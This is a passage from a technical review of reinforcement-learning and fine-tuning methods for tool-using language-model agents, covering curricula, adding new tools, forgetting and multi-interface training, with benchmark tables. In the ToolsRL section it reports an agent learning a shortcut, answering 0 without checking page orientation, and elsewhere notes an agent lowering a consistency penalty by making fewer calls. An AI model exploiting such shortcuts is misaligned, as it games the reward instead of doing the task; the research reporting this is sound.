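The reward schedule has three stages, and the agent's recent scores on each part of the task determine when it moves on:

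1. The format counts 2.5 times as much as usual, and the other parts count half.
2. The format counts less, tool names and argument names count 1.5 times as much as usual, and argument values still count half.
3. Argument values count 2.5 times as much as usual, and tool names and argument names count half.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ToolRL alone scored 56.96 on BFCL V3. The score rose to 59.55 with the selection rule, 59.95 with the reward schedule, and 60.25 with both. On API-Bank, a benchmark of conversations that need tools, using both raised the score from 61.81 to 64.99. It is unclear which component helps more, because another table in the paper lists a BFCL score of 60.48 for the selection rule alone, which is higher than the full method's score.

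ToolSample probably shifts training towards examples with more available tools, although it chooses examples without counting tools. Feng and colleagues found that average rewards fell, and their variance rose, as the number of available tools increased. They classed examples as easy or hard by the number of tools, arguments and conversational turns, and ToolSample mostly removed examples resembling the easy ones. It left out 38% of the examples in the middle of training and 46% towards the end.

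### MATCH: following the agent's current ability

ToolSample's thresholds stay fixed while the agent improves, so an example of middling difficulty at the start may be trivial ten epochs later. *MATCH* deals with this by updating each example's difficulty and measuring it against the current average. The difficulty d is

d = 1 − R̂, where R̂ = η R̂_old + (1 − η) R̃.

Here R̃ is the average reward of the latest four attempts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and R̂_old is the previous smoothed reward. The constant η sets how slowly the estimate changes. To set the starting values, the model attempts each example 128 times before training.

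In each epoch, MATCH trains on every example whose difficulty is within 0.3 of the mean. It also takes the hardest 30% of the examples above that band. The following numbers are invented to show one selection step for a set of 100 examples:

| Number of examples | Difficulty | Number selected |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.80 to 0.98 (average 0.90) | 6 |

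The mean difficulty is

(40 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.90) / 100 = 0.38,

so the band runs from 0.08 to 0.68. The 40 easiest examples fall below it. Of the 20 above it, MATCH takes the six hardest, for a total of 46.

The agent then attempts the selected examples. A call scores 0.4 for the right tool name, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and a final 0.3 if the values are right too. A call with the wrong tool name scores 0, even if its arguments match the reference answer. Suppose four attempts at an example with difficulty 0.40 score 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The average is 0.525, excluding a small reward for format. If η is 0.5 (also an invented value), the new smoothed reward is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.525, or about 0.56, and the difficulty rises to 0.44.

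The schedule can return to easier examples. Once the mean difficulty falls below 0.3, the band extends to zero and includes every mastered example again. MATCH still leaves out 70% of the examples above the band, so late in training it may remove more hard examples than easy ones.

#### How much the curriculum contributes

The MATCH team used the same base model and the same 4,000 training examples as Feng and colleagues. They trained agents with three different rewards, each with and without the curriculum:

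| Reward | API-Bank, no curriculum | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL V3, no curriculum | BFCL V3, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH's reward | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |
| ToolRL's reward | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Right or wrong only | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |

The curriculum helped in all six comparisons. The agents without it trained on all 4,000 examples in every epoch, so the gain did not come from extra training.

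The size of the gain on API-Bank is less certain. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 597 questions, on which the full method answered 33 more correctly than the version without the curriculum. Of those 33, 27 came from the 131 questions at the hardest level, where the agent must plan and find the right tools before calling them. The improvement also depended on the settings. With random initial difficulties, the score was 65.83, slightly worse than with no curriculum. The team apparently chose the band width and share of hard examples that gave the best API-Bank accuracy, so the gain of 3.25 points on BFCL V3 is probably a better guide.

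MATCH's lead over ToolSample is even less reliable. MATCH reports an advantage of 7.20 points on API-Bank, but its ToolSample score appears to be taken directly from Feng and colleagues' ToolSample paper. The two teams got different API-Bank scores even for the untrained model, 62.48 in MATCH and 58.29 in ToolSample.

Small differences in testing can easily have this effect. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that BFCL's multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3% with the random seed and by 6 to 8% with how the software wrote the conversation history into the prompt. Adding a few instructions to the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7 to 37.2, and reinforcement learning then added only 2.2 points. The multi-turn gains within each paper, about 5 points for ToolSample and 7 for MATCH's curriculum, are larger than the variation between seeds, so they are probably real.

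### ToolsRL: rewarding tool use before answers

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) stage the reward differently in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, trained with a method called ToolsRL, answers questions about images and can zoom in, rotate or flip an image, draw lines and mark points. For the first 200 training steps, it earns rewards for using the tools well, such as by zooming in on the right object or turning a page upright. For the next 200, it earns rewards for correct answers and can use the tools freely. Both stages also give a small reward for correct format.

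The first stage had a lasting effect on how often the agent used its tools. In the second stage, it made about three to five tool calls per question, although the reward no longer depended on them. An agent rewarded only for its answers throughout training made about one call per question.

The staged agent scored 77.3 on scanned documents that the researchers had rotated or flipped, compared with 62.6 for the answer-only agent. An agent given both kinds of reward at once scored only 58.1, so the timing of the rewards seems to matter for this task. Timing made no clear difference on questions about tables, where all three agents scored between 70 and 71.

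The prompts changed along with the reward. They listed only the tools that each type of task needed in the first stage, and all six tools in the second. The candidate set therefore grew, much as it does in Confucius, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this growth from that of the reward. The staged agent also trained for 200 more steps than the answer-only agent.

Dong and colleagues also removed a shortcut that the agent had learned in a first-stage exercise. The agent had to turn a page upright and then give the number of the upright image, with the original numbered 0. Because some of the original pages were already upright, it learned to answer 0 without checking. The researchers removed those pages so that the shortcut would fail, and accuracy on the rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4. The order of the stages was the same in both versions, so the shortcut disappeared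 because of the change to the data.

### Whether the order itself matters

ToolSample and MATCH change both how much the agent practices on each example and when, so their results, like those of the Confucius ablations, do not isolate the effect of order.

In a large set of experiments, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* compared random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, giving every model the same number of updates. For one type of arithmetic problem, models trained on solutions of one to five steps and were tested on solutions of up to 18. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 1B solved 28% of the longest problems with the easy-to-hard schedule and 27% with random sampling. The other models showed no consistent advantage either, whether they learned by reinforcement or by imitation. Mordig and colleagues suggest that order should matter less if models learn surface patterns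 instead of the underlying rules. If so, reordering examples would be a poor remedy for an agent that has memorised tool names.

*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a smaller study that trained a language model to write neural network designs, using the same examples in curriculum order and in random order. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five steps, and the curriculum was clearly better at only one. But random order was less stable, and in one epoch the model produced no working design in 15 tries. The study tested only one random order, so the instability could be due to chance.

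Training in stages can also hurt performance. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (107 million parameters) to reason about people and objects in short stories. In one comparison, they made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant events and people, which resembles adding distractor tools. With total training held equal, mixing all difficulty levels from the start worked best, three stages did worse, and six did worse still. They attribute this to forgetting, since each stage replaced the previous one. Staged tool introduction could avoid this problem if the agent kept practising with the old tools.

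The positive results mostly concern which examples the model trains on:

- *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes a method that predicts which tasks will produce varied rewards and favours them. Over 168 training runs, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for uniform sampling. The experiment tried several learning rates for each method, because a curriculum changes the size of the updates and one shared rate could favour either side.
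- *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a schedule that replaces mastered questions with harder ones. It beat random sampling while using 13,100 questions per epoch instead of 100,000.
- Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, compared difficulty levels on school mathematics problems, re-estimating the difficulty as the model learned. Moving from medium to moderately hard problems gave 65.9% accuracy, against 64.5% for staying at medium. Going on to still harder problems lowered accuracy to 64.1%. These are averages of three runs, so the differences are suggestive at best.

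The clearest evidence that order helps comes from pretraining on general text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data from three successful curricula, shuffled it and trained on it again. The shuffled data worked better than ordinary random data but not as well as the ordered data. However, the comparison favored the ordered versions, because it used only curricula that reached a high score early and only the data up to the best checkpoint.

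Together, these results give developers good reason to favour examples that the agent can solve only some of the time, at least in reinforcement learning, but much less reason to expect a benefit from the order of examples alone.

### Why higher scores do not show less interface dependence

API-Bank and BFCL V3 keep their tools' ordinary names, so an agent can score higher on them while still choosing tools by name. ToolsRL used the same tool names in both training stages and in its accuracy tests.

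Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, show that a higher score on the training benchmark can be misleading. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BFCL tasks, and its average score on other BFCL tasks rose from 3.5 to 16.75. On ACEBench, which has different tools and requires a different format for tool calls, its score fell from 26 before fine-tuning to zero afterwards. When they let the model use its training format on ACEBench, the score fell only from 31.6 to 24.1, so the change of format caused most of the drop.

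MATCH's reward does not prevent this kind of dependence. It requires the exact tool name, but when the names never change, a model receives the same 0.4 whether it memorised the name or chose it by reading the descriptions.

Any robustness to renamed tools is more likely to come from the training data than from the curriculum. Of the 4,000 examples that both MATCH and ToolSample use, 1,000 have masked function names, so the agent has to identify the tool from its description instead of relying on a memorised name. If a fully trained MATCH agent passed a rename test, these examples could be the reason, regardless of the curriculum's effect. A fair test would compare agents trained with and without the curriculum, then repeat the comparison using training data without masked names.

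The curriculum could still have an indirect effect by changing how often the agent practises on masked examples. Suppose an agent trained with ToolSample has mastered half of the 3,000 ordinary examples and none of the masked ones. Dropping the mastered examples raises the masked share from 25% to 40%. If Qiu and colleagues' analysis carries over to tools, the agent should then learn more quickly to use the descriptions. MATCH could have the opposite effect, because it leaves out most of the examples above its band, and masked examples may be among the hardest. Neither team reports how many masked examples its schedule selected.

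## Adding new tools to an agent already trained on others

A developer who holds tools back eventually has to give them to an agent that has learned to work without them. The agent may then keep using the tools it knows, or it may learn the new ones and lose its skill with the old ones. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this as a dilemma in *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents*, because a system that adapts readily tends to forget, while one that changes little does not adapt.

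*ToolAnchor* calls the failure to take up new tools "behavioral inertia". It differs from interface overfitting because the old tools still work under their old names. The agent gets no error message and makes no legacy calls, but it solves fewer tasks than it could.

### An agent that kept searching the web

ToolAnchor studies Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with five tools: web search, web browsing, a Python interpreter, academic paper search and a file parser. ToolAnchor adds three visual tools. One describes an image, another returns a bounding box (the coordinates of a rectangle around an object), and the third crops the image to that box and searches the web for similar pictures.

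They then ran the agent on 100 tasks from VDR-Bench, a set of questions about images that also require web searches, and gave two general-purpose models the same tasks and tools. The table shows the average number of calls per task.

| Tool | Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Web browsing | 9.62 | 2.72 | 4.42 |
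| Other old tools | 0.98 | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| Image description (new) | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| Bounding box (new) | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Crop and search (new) | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
| New tools' share of all calls | 8% | 38% | 26% |

The Qwen3 model is the closer comparison, since it has the same size and architecture as Tongyi DeepResearch. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because Tongyi DeepResearch made far more calls of every kind. It made three calls to new tools per task, compared with about five for the other models, and it requested image descriptions as often as Gemini did. It mainly underused the bounding-box and crop tools, which an agent has to use together.

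### What changing one decision achieved

The researchers next took 100 failed VDR-Bench runs and asked a stronger "teacher" model to replace one decision in each. Tongyi DeepResearch then continued on its own from that point. It succeeded in 23% of the runs with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the teacher and in 17% with GPT-5. When it continued from its original decision instead, it succeeded in 11%, since its output varies between attempts. The replacements added 12 and 6 percentage points, and with only 100 runs the smaller gain could easily be chance.

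On text-search tasks, where the visual tools don't help, success rose from 4% to 9% in one case and 6% in the other. Some of the benefit on visual tasks may therefore come from a stronger model making a better decision.

One failed run shows that an agent can call a new tool and still waste it. The question was about a video-game character in a green hood. The agent tried its familiar file parser on the picture, which failed, and then used the bounding-box and crop tools correctly. Several of the results named the game EvoWorld.io, but the agent dismissed them as generic, went back to broad text searches and gave a wrong answer at step 93. The teacher's replacement was a web search for the developer of EvoWorld.io. This is a call to an old tool, but it follows up what the new one found. (The teacher thought that this lead was wrong too, but better than abandoning the visual evidence.)

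### The ToolAnchor method

To turn such corrections into training data, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the agent with all eight tools on their training tasks, 1,500 text searches and 1,500 visual ones, and collected the failed runs.
2. A teacher read each failed run and chose the decision whose replacement seemed most likely to change the outcome.
3. The teacher then wrote a new thought and tool call, using only what the agent had seen before that decision. Software executed the call.
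4. The agent continued from there three times. The researchers kept the new decision if at least one attempt succeeded and a separate model judged that the change had helped.
5. They fine-tuned the agent to reproduce the new thought and call. The rest of the run did not count towards the loss.
6. They trained the agent further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

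The check in step 4 is lenient. About 34% of the replacements led to at least one success, and the judge accepted 95% of those. But if every failed visual run has an 11% chance of succeeding on each retry, about 30% would succeed at least once in three retries without any correction (1 − 0.89³). For text searches, the same calculation gives 12%. So some of the replacements that the researchers kept probably made no difference.

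The table shows the final success rates. GAIA tests general assistance and BrowseComp tests difficult web searches.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp | VDR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, old tools only | 70.9 | 43.4 | 7.5 |
| With visual tools, no further training | 70.3 | 42.5 | 16.6 |
| With visual tools and plain reinforcement learning | 70.3 | 41.5 | 21.6 |
| With visual tools and ToolAnchor | 74.5 | 45.0 | 28.8 |
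| Vision-DeepResearch, trained for visual search | 55.2 | 18.5 | 37.8 |

On VDR-Bench, ToolAnchor beat plain reinforcement learning by 7.2 points, which is more than chance would normally produce with 500 test tasks. Its leads of 4.2 and 3.5 points on the other benchmarks could be due to chance, because those tests have only 165 and 200 tasks, but these results do suggest that the agent kept its old skills.

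The ablations support most of the steps. Fine-tuning on unchecked replacements worked poorly, especially on BrowseComp. Fine-tuning on checked replacements did better on BrowseComp and VDR-Bench, but still fell short of the full method, which adds reinforcement learning. Replacing the decision the teacher chose rescued more runs than replacing a random decision, the first error or the last error.

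*ToolAnchor* does not report how often the agent used the visual tools after training. The agent could have scored higher because it used the new tools more often, used their results better, or searched better in general.

### What this means for a planned schedule

The call counts come from models with different training histories, so they cannot establish that late introduction caused the inertia. Testing that would require a second copy of Tongyi DeepResearch trained on all eight tools from the start. The closest comparison is Vision-DeepResearch, which learned its visual tools as part of its main training and did better on VDR-Bench. But it is a different model that takes images as input directly, and it trained on five times as many examples.

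The first stage was also unusually long. Tongyi DeepResearch had finished its training before the new tools arrived, whereas a planned schedule could introduce them while the agent's habits are still forming. In reinforcement learning there is a good reason to expect this to help, since an agent learns only from what it tries. Suppose it uses a new tool in a share q of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts, the number in the ToolAnchor experiments, then includes at least one use of the tool with probability

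1 − (1 − q)¹⁶.

This is 97% when q is 0.2, but only 15% when q is 0.01. The agent also has to succeed in the attempt before it can learn anything useful from it. Tongyi DeepResearch still tried its new tools fairly often, which may be why plain reinforcement learning gained five points.

For trajectory fine-tuning, the stages might have to be very short. Lv and colleagues tested what happens when a tool returns a message that it is obsolete and names a replacement. Before fine-tuning, the message lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.5 points. The loss was 48.2 points after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 45.3 after 800, so nearly all of the damage occurred within the first 200 steps. The fine-tuned agent often treated the message as a successful result and continued with its original plan. An agent trained with reinforcement learning switched to the replacement immediately. These tests measure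 an agent's first reaction to a new tool, and a little training on that tool might correct the failure.

### ToolEVO: training on tools that change

An agent can also practise switching from a familiar tool to a new one. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called ToolEVO. The agent's prompt describes one version of the tools, but the server runs another, in which GPT-4 has changed names, parameters and response formats. If the agent calls an outdated tool, the server returns an error that recommends the new one.

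During data collection, the model uses Monte Carlo tree search, exploring several possible calls at each step and returning to the most promising ones. It learns to reflect on errors and, after a new tool works, to write a description of the tool into its own prompt. The researchers collected about 30,000 trajectories this way and fine-tuned the model on successful ones. For comparison, they trained a second agent on trajectories collected with the same search but unchanged tools.

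The table shows average accuracy on easy and hard questions. In the last column, the server's changes were new to every agent.

| Agent | Tools unchanged (easy / hard) | ToolEVO's training changes (easy / hard) | New changes (easy / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, not fine-tuned | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unchanged tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
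| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, not fine-tuned | 48.2 / 14.8 | 41.5 / 13.5 | 42.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, unchanged tools | 68.8 / 30.8 | 40.8 / 17.3 | 47.8 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 / 31.5 | 68.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 27.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on easy questions by 35 points when the tools stayed the same, but by only 10 when the server made new changes. ToolEVO kept most of its gain in both cases. Without the step that updates the prompt, its score on new changes fell from 61.6 to 55.4, and without reflection on incorrect calls it fell to 41.7. In separate tests, changing parameters did more harm than changing names.

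The prompt in ToolEVO is out of date, unlike in a rename test, so even an agent that reads every description carefully will begin with the wrong call. ToolEVO teaches agents to use error messages, and its results do not show how much they rely on descriptions. It also has no stages, and the agent has to replace tools. This is easier to learn from an error message than using an optional extra tool, because ignoring the extra tool never causes an error.

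### Forgetting the earlier tools

Researchers usually measure forgetting by retesting the model on every earlier tool after each stage. *COLT* (2025), which adds tools to a video question-answering model, subtracts the model's current accuracy with each tool from its best accuracy with that tool, then averages the differences.

*Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) reports that models taught a series of arithmetic functions forgot less if they learned to call tools than if they learned to produce the answers themselves. But calling tools does not prevent forgetting. In *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (2026), B, Chatterjee and Bhatta trained Llama 3.1 8B on four groups of tools in turn, without returning to earlier groups. In one version, the model's accuracy in choosing tools from the first group fell from about 87% immediately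 after learning that group to 64.3% after learning the last. This was a student project with a single run.

*Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) added three tools to DeepEyesV2, an agent that answers questions about images and could already crop them. The new tools read text, detect objects and estimate depth. The researchers trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each tool on 739 to 1,463 examples. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, COTEX.

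| Method and stage | Cropping (old tool) | Text | Detection | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new tools | 81.7 | | | |
| Ordinary, after text | 79.1 | 31.9 | | |
| Ordinary, after detection | 75.9 | 41.6 | 50.6 | |
| Ordinary, after depth | 75.9 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 64.9 |
| COTEX, after text | 81.7 | 46.4 | | |
| COTEX, after detection | 83.8 | 45.8 | 50.6 | |
| COTEX, after depth | 80.6 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 93.5 |

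COTEX looks for the directions in the agent's weights that most affect which existing tool it chooses. It then prevents a new adapter from changing the weights in those directions by requiring UᵀΔW = 0, where the columns of U are the directions and ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights. This preserved cropping better than ordinary fine-tuning did, but detection still fell by 15 points when the agent learned to estimate depth. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on text tasks rose as the agent learned other tools.

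Apparent forgetting may also be a failure to call a tool. After all three stages of COTEX, the agent called the detector on only 32.2% of detection tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 82.8%, and accuracy recovered from 35.6% to 47.1%. However, the researchers measured the recovery on the same 87 examples they used for reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over to new images.

New tools can also crowd out old ones. *TokMem* (2025) describes a method that represents each tool with one learned token and adds ten tools in each of five rounds. Without a correction, the newer tokens grew larger in magnitude and competed with the older ones when the model chose a tool. Training the rest of the model at the same time caused severe forgetting.

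#### How well replay works

The simplest way to keep old tools in the training data is replay, which adds some earlier examples to each new stage. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with enough capacity need not forget as long as its training loss includes past data. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model's accuracy on old material fell from 100% to 5.43% after plain fine-tuning on a new task, but only to 97.83% with replay. Replay did not hurt performance on the new task. On separate prompts that required a strict response, replay preserved only 73.96%. This matters for tools because a tool call has to follow an exact format.

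There is less evidence for tools themselves. *TInR* (2026) trained a model on one set of tools, then on a second set while replaying 50 of the 398 old examples. Accuracy fell from 60.55% to 58.29% on the old tools and rose from 15.53% to 59.12% on the new ones. The experiment did not include a version without replay, so it does not show how much replay contributed.

Some of replay's benefit may come from the additional training. In *KV-Skill* (2026), a model's score on its first skill was 76.3 after it learned two more skills without replay and 80.3 with replay of earlier skills. A control given the same amount of additional training scored 78.3, about halfway between the two.

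### Choices when adding a tool

A developer who already has all the tools has little reason to hold some back until training has converged. When a tool arrives later, retraining from scratch may require too much computation. *SpaceTools* (2025), on a spatial reasoning agent, reports that adding a tool takes at most about 40% of the computation of full training, because the first stage of training can be reused. A developer with several checkpoints could try the new tool briefly with each and continue from the one that learns to use it most readily, provided it also does well on the old tasks.

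The right amount of replay is uncertain. The 50 old examples in TInR made up about 12% of the second stage. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) tested shares from 0% to 50% in a very small model that had to retain its conversational ability. The model scored 0.9 with no replay, 0.8 with 10% and 1.0 with 25% or more. A share between 10% and 25% is a reasonable starting point, but the developer should test each old tool separately.

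Replay could also make inertia worse. Old trajectories show the agent solving tasks without the new tool, and if the new tool would do some of those tasks better, replaying them teaches the agent not to use it. The developer could leave out such trajectories or record new ones with the new tool available. Replay also keeps the old names unchanged, so good retention is not evidence that the agent depends less on the interface.

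The most direct sign that an agent is ignoring a new tool is that it calls the tool less often, on tasks that need it, than a similar model without the specialised training. To find out whether the agent can't use the new tool or just defaults to an old one, the developer can remove the old tool from the prompt. If accuracy rises, the agent was already able to use the new tool.

A high call rate does not guarantee accuracy, however. After reinforcement learning, DeepEyesV2 still used its depth tool on every depth task, but its accuracy had fallen from 93.5% to 74.0%. The developer should also read what the agent does after each call, because an agent that discards the result, as in the green-hood run, will still have a normal call count.

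## Training on varied interfaces as an alternative or a complement

The staged schedules all keep each tool's name the same throughout training, so an agent is never penalised for relying on a memorised name. Multi-interface training presents the same tasks with different tool names, orders or descriptions, or adds distractor tools, so that a memorised name or list position sometimes leads to the wrong call. In Qiu and colleagues' analysis, this raises m, the share of training examples on which the shortcut fails.

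Researchers have tested training on varied interfaces more directly than staged tool introduction, by running the trained agents on changed interfaces. The results favour varied training, although some of the largest reported gains come from how the tests presented the tools rather than from the training.

### Early versions: masking names and separating format from reasoning

The simplest version is function masking. Tajdini and colleagues describe its use in Hammer, a 2025 project on small function-calling models. During training, random strings replace the names of tools and arguments, so forecast(city, date) might become x7q(k2, p9). The agent can't infer what a tool does from a random string, so it has to use the description. Masking leaves other cues in place, such as the tool's position in the list.

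Agent-FLAN, from 2024, changed the training trajectories instead. Gu and colleagues say its developers wanted to separate learning an output format from learning to reason, so that the agent would not overfit to one interface. In the PIPE rename tests, its performance often fell less than that of the AgentLM models. Gu and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not train versions of Agent-FLAN with and without the separation.

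The scores are also weak evidence for Agent-FLAN's design. In four of the six environments, it scored below 10 even with the original names, so its scores there could not fall far. In WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to zero with meaningless tokens. DataBase was the only environment where it scored reasonably well and lost almost nothing, and two of the three AgentLM models lost nothing there.

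### ToolRL-DR: training on perturbed examples

Roboticists often train a robot in simulations with varied textures, masses and friction, so that it is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in the real world. They call this domain randomization. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to tool calls. It takes 199 single requests from existing tests and changes them in 22 ways, each based on a reported software fault or an earlier study.

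The training method, ToolRL-DR, starts from ToolRL, the reinforcement-learning recipe that ToolSample also builds on. It replaces all of ToolRL's roughly 4,000 training examples with perturbed ones, using 16 of the 22 kinds of change. It omits the other six, in which a tool's first call fails, because a fixed set of examples cannot reproduce a failure that happens while a tool is running.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent lost to each group of changes. All three agents use Qwen2.5-3B.

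| Group of changes | Example | Before training | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | a typo in the request | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Added tools | a duplicate with the right tool's name but the wrong parameters | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Cost and speed | a tool whose name suggests a bargain but whose description gives a higher price | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Failed calls (not in training) | the first call times out | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

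ToolRL-DR closed about 26% of ToolRL's gap on cost and speed and 27% of its gap on failed calls, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Ordinary ToolRL training had widened the gap on failed calls from 23.7 points in the untrained model to 31.5, and ToolRL-DR only brought it back to about the untrained level. On cost and speed, ToolRL-DR improved well beyond the untrained model.

The two gains also have different causes. After a failed call, the ToolRL agent gave up in 380 tasks and made a wrong call in 428, while the ToolRL-DR agent gave up in about 240 and made a wrong call in about 462. The ToolRL-DR agent was more persistent, which is useful but has little to do with whether it reads tool descriptions.

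The cost-and-speed group is a better test of interface shortcuts, because the name suggests one tool and the description another. Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent only on changed wording and added tools. Its accuracy on the cost-and-speed group was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for ToolRL and 30.3% for an agent whose training included cost-and-speed changes. So training on other kinds of change produced more than a third of the improvement, and the rest required training on cost-and-speed changes.

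Training on perturbed examples did not help with the added tools, most of which are duplicates that share the correct tool's name. The researchers suspect that the model is too small to tell the duplicates apart. But a larger model does not solve the cost-and-speed problem. LoopTool, another family of tool-using models, lost 42.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 50.9 at 32 billion.

A developer may not need to perturb every example. A version trained on about half ordinary and half perturbed examples lost 36.4 points on cost and speed, nearly three quarters of the full version's improvement, and did as well as the full version on failed calls.

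### CIPR: penalising inconsistent choices

An agent that trains on several interfaces could still learn a separate shortcut for each. Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which Tajdini and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses this by comparing the agent's choices across interfaces. It prepares each training example in two versions:

1. In the first version, neutral names replace the original ones, so forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The same replacement applies to the request, earlier turns and the correct answer. The descriptions do not change.
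2. In the second version, every tool also gets a "twin", a copy that is worse for the task. Its description may call it deprecated or slower, or it may lack an argument that the task needs. All the tools then get new neutral names and a new order.

The agent learns to solve the task in both versions, and training penalizes it when its choices differ between them. When the agent is deployed, a software adapter replaces the real names in the prompt with neutral ones and translates the agent's calls back.

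#### How the penalty works

At each decision, the agent can call one of the tools or answer without a call. Let q(a) be the probability that it chooses action a in the first version and p(a) the probability that it chooses the matching action in the second. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

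Suppose that an agent has a forecast tool and a map tool, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | First version, q | Second version, p |
|---|---|---|
| Call the forecast tool | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Call the map tool | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Answer without a call | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty is

0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.555 + 0 = 0.32.

If training moves p to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.05, and it is zero when the two columns match. Training adjusts only p, and q is a fixed target.

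A twin has no counterpart in the first version, so its q would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. CIPR uses a tiny value instead, 10⁻¹² in the published runs, so even a small probability on a twin brings a large penalty. If the agent shifts 0.1 of the forecast tool's 0.8 probability to its twin, the penalty is about 2.4, more than seven times the penalty for the much larger shift in the table.

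CIPR applies the penalty in two ways. The first, K₁, takes one response, changes only the tool names in it and checks whether the agent would still make the same choices at each step. This version has no twins. The second, K₂, lets the agent respond several times to each full version of the prompt and compares its average choices, because extra tools may call for different reasoning. The total loss is

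L = L_task + λ₁K₁ + λ₂K₂,

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

The equal-reward argument no longer holds under this loss, because the loss penalizes an agent for treating equivalent interfaces differently. But an agent that makes the same wrong choice in both versions incurs no penalty, so it still has to learn which tool is right from the task loss. An agent can also become more consistent by making fewer calls. In one set of tests with 30,012 items, an agent trained with CIPR failed to make any call on 388 more items than one trained with ToolRL.

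### How much of the gain comes from the neutral names

Tajdini and colleagues tested their agents on 2,501 requests from BFCL with 13 kinds of change absent from training. The hardest changes add a second tool that does the same job at a different price or speed. In one example, religion.get_origin costs $0.210 per call and religion.get_origin_1 costs $0.010, so the tool with the plain name is the more expensive one. In the explicit version, the agent is told to use the cheaper or faster tool. In the implicit version, it is told only to describe the tools before acting, so it is debatable whether choosing the expensive one is a mistake.

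The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B. "Multi-interface" means training on both versions of each example without the penalty.

| Training | Names in the test | Unchanged interface | Typos and distractors | Cost and speed (explicit) | Cost and speed (implicit) | Mean of the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| None | neutral | 61.5 | 59.3 | 41.9 | 28.5 | 43.2 |
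| Standard (ToolRL) | original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
| Standard (ToolRL) | neutral | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 |
| Multi-interface | neutral | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| CIPR | neutral | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 |

The mean rises from 40.6 with standard training to 54.2 with multi-interface training and 56.1 with CIPR. But the standard agent was tested with the original names and the other two with neutral ones. Giving the standard agent neutral names, with no further training, raises its mean to 49.5. Of the 15.5-point gain, 8.9 points therefore come from the names in the test, 4.7 from the varied training and 1.9 from the penalty. Each figure is based on one training run, so the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance.

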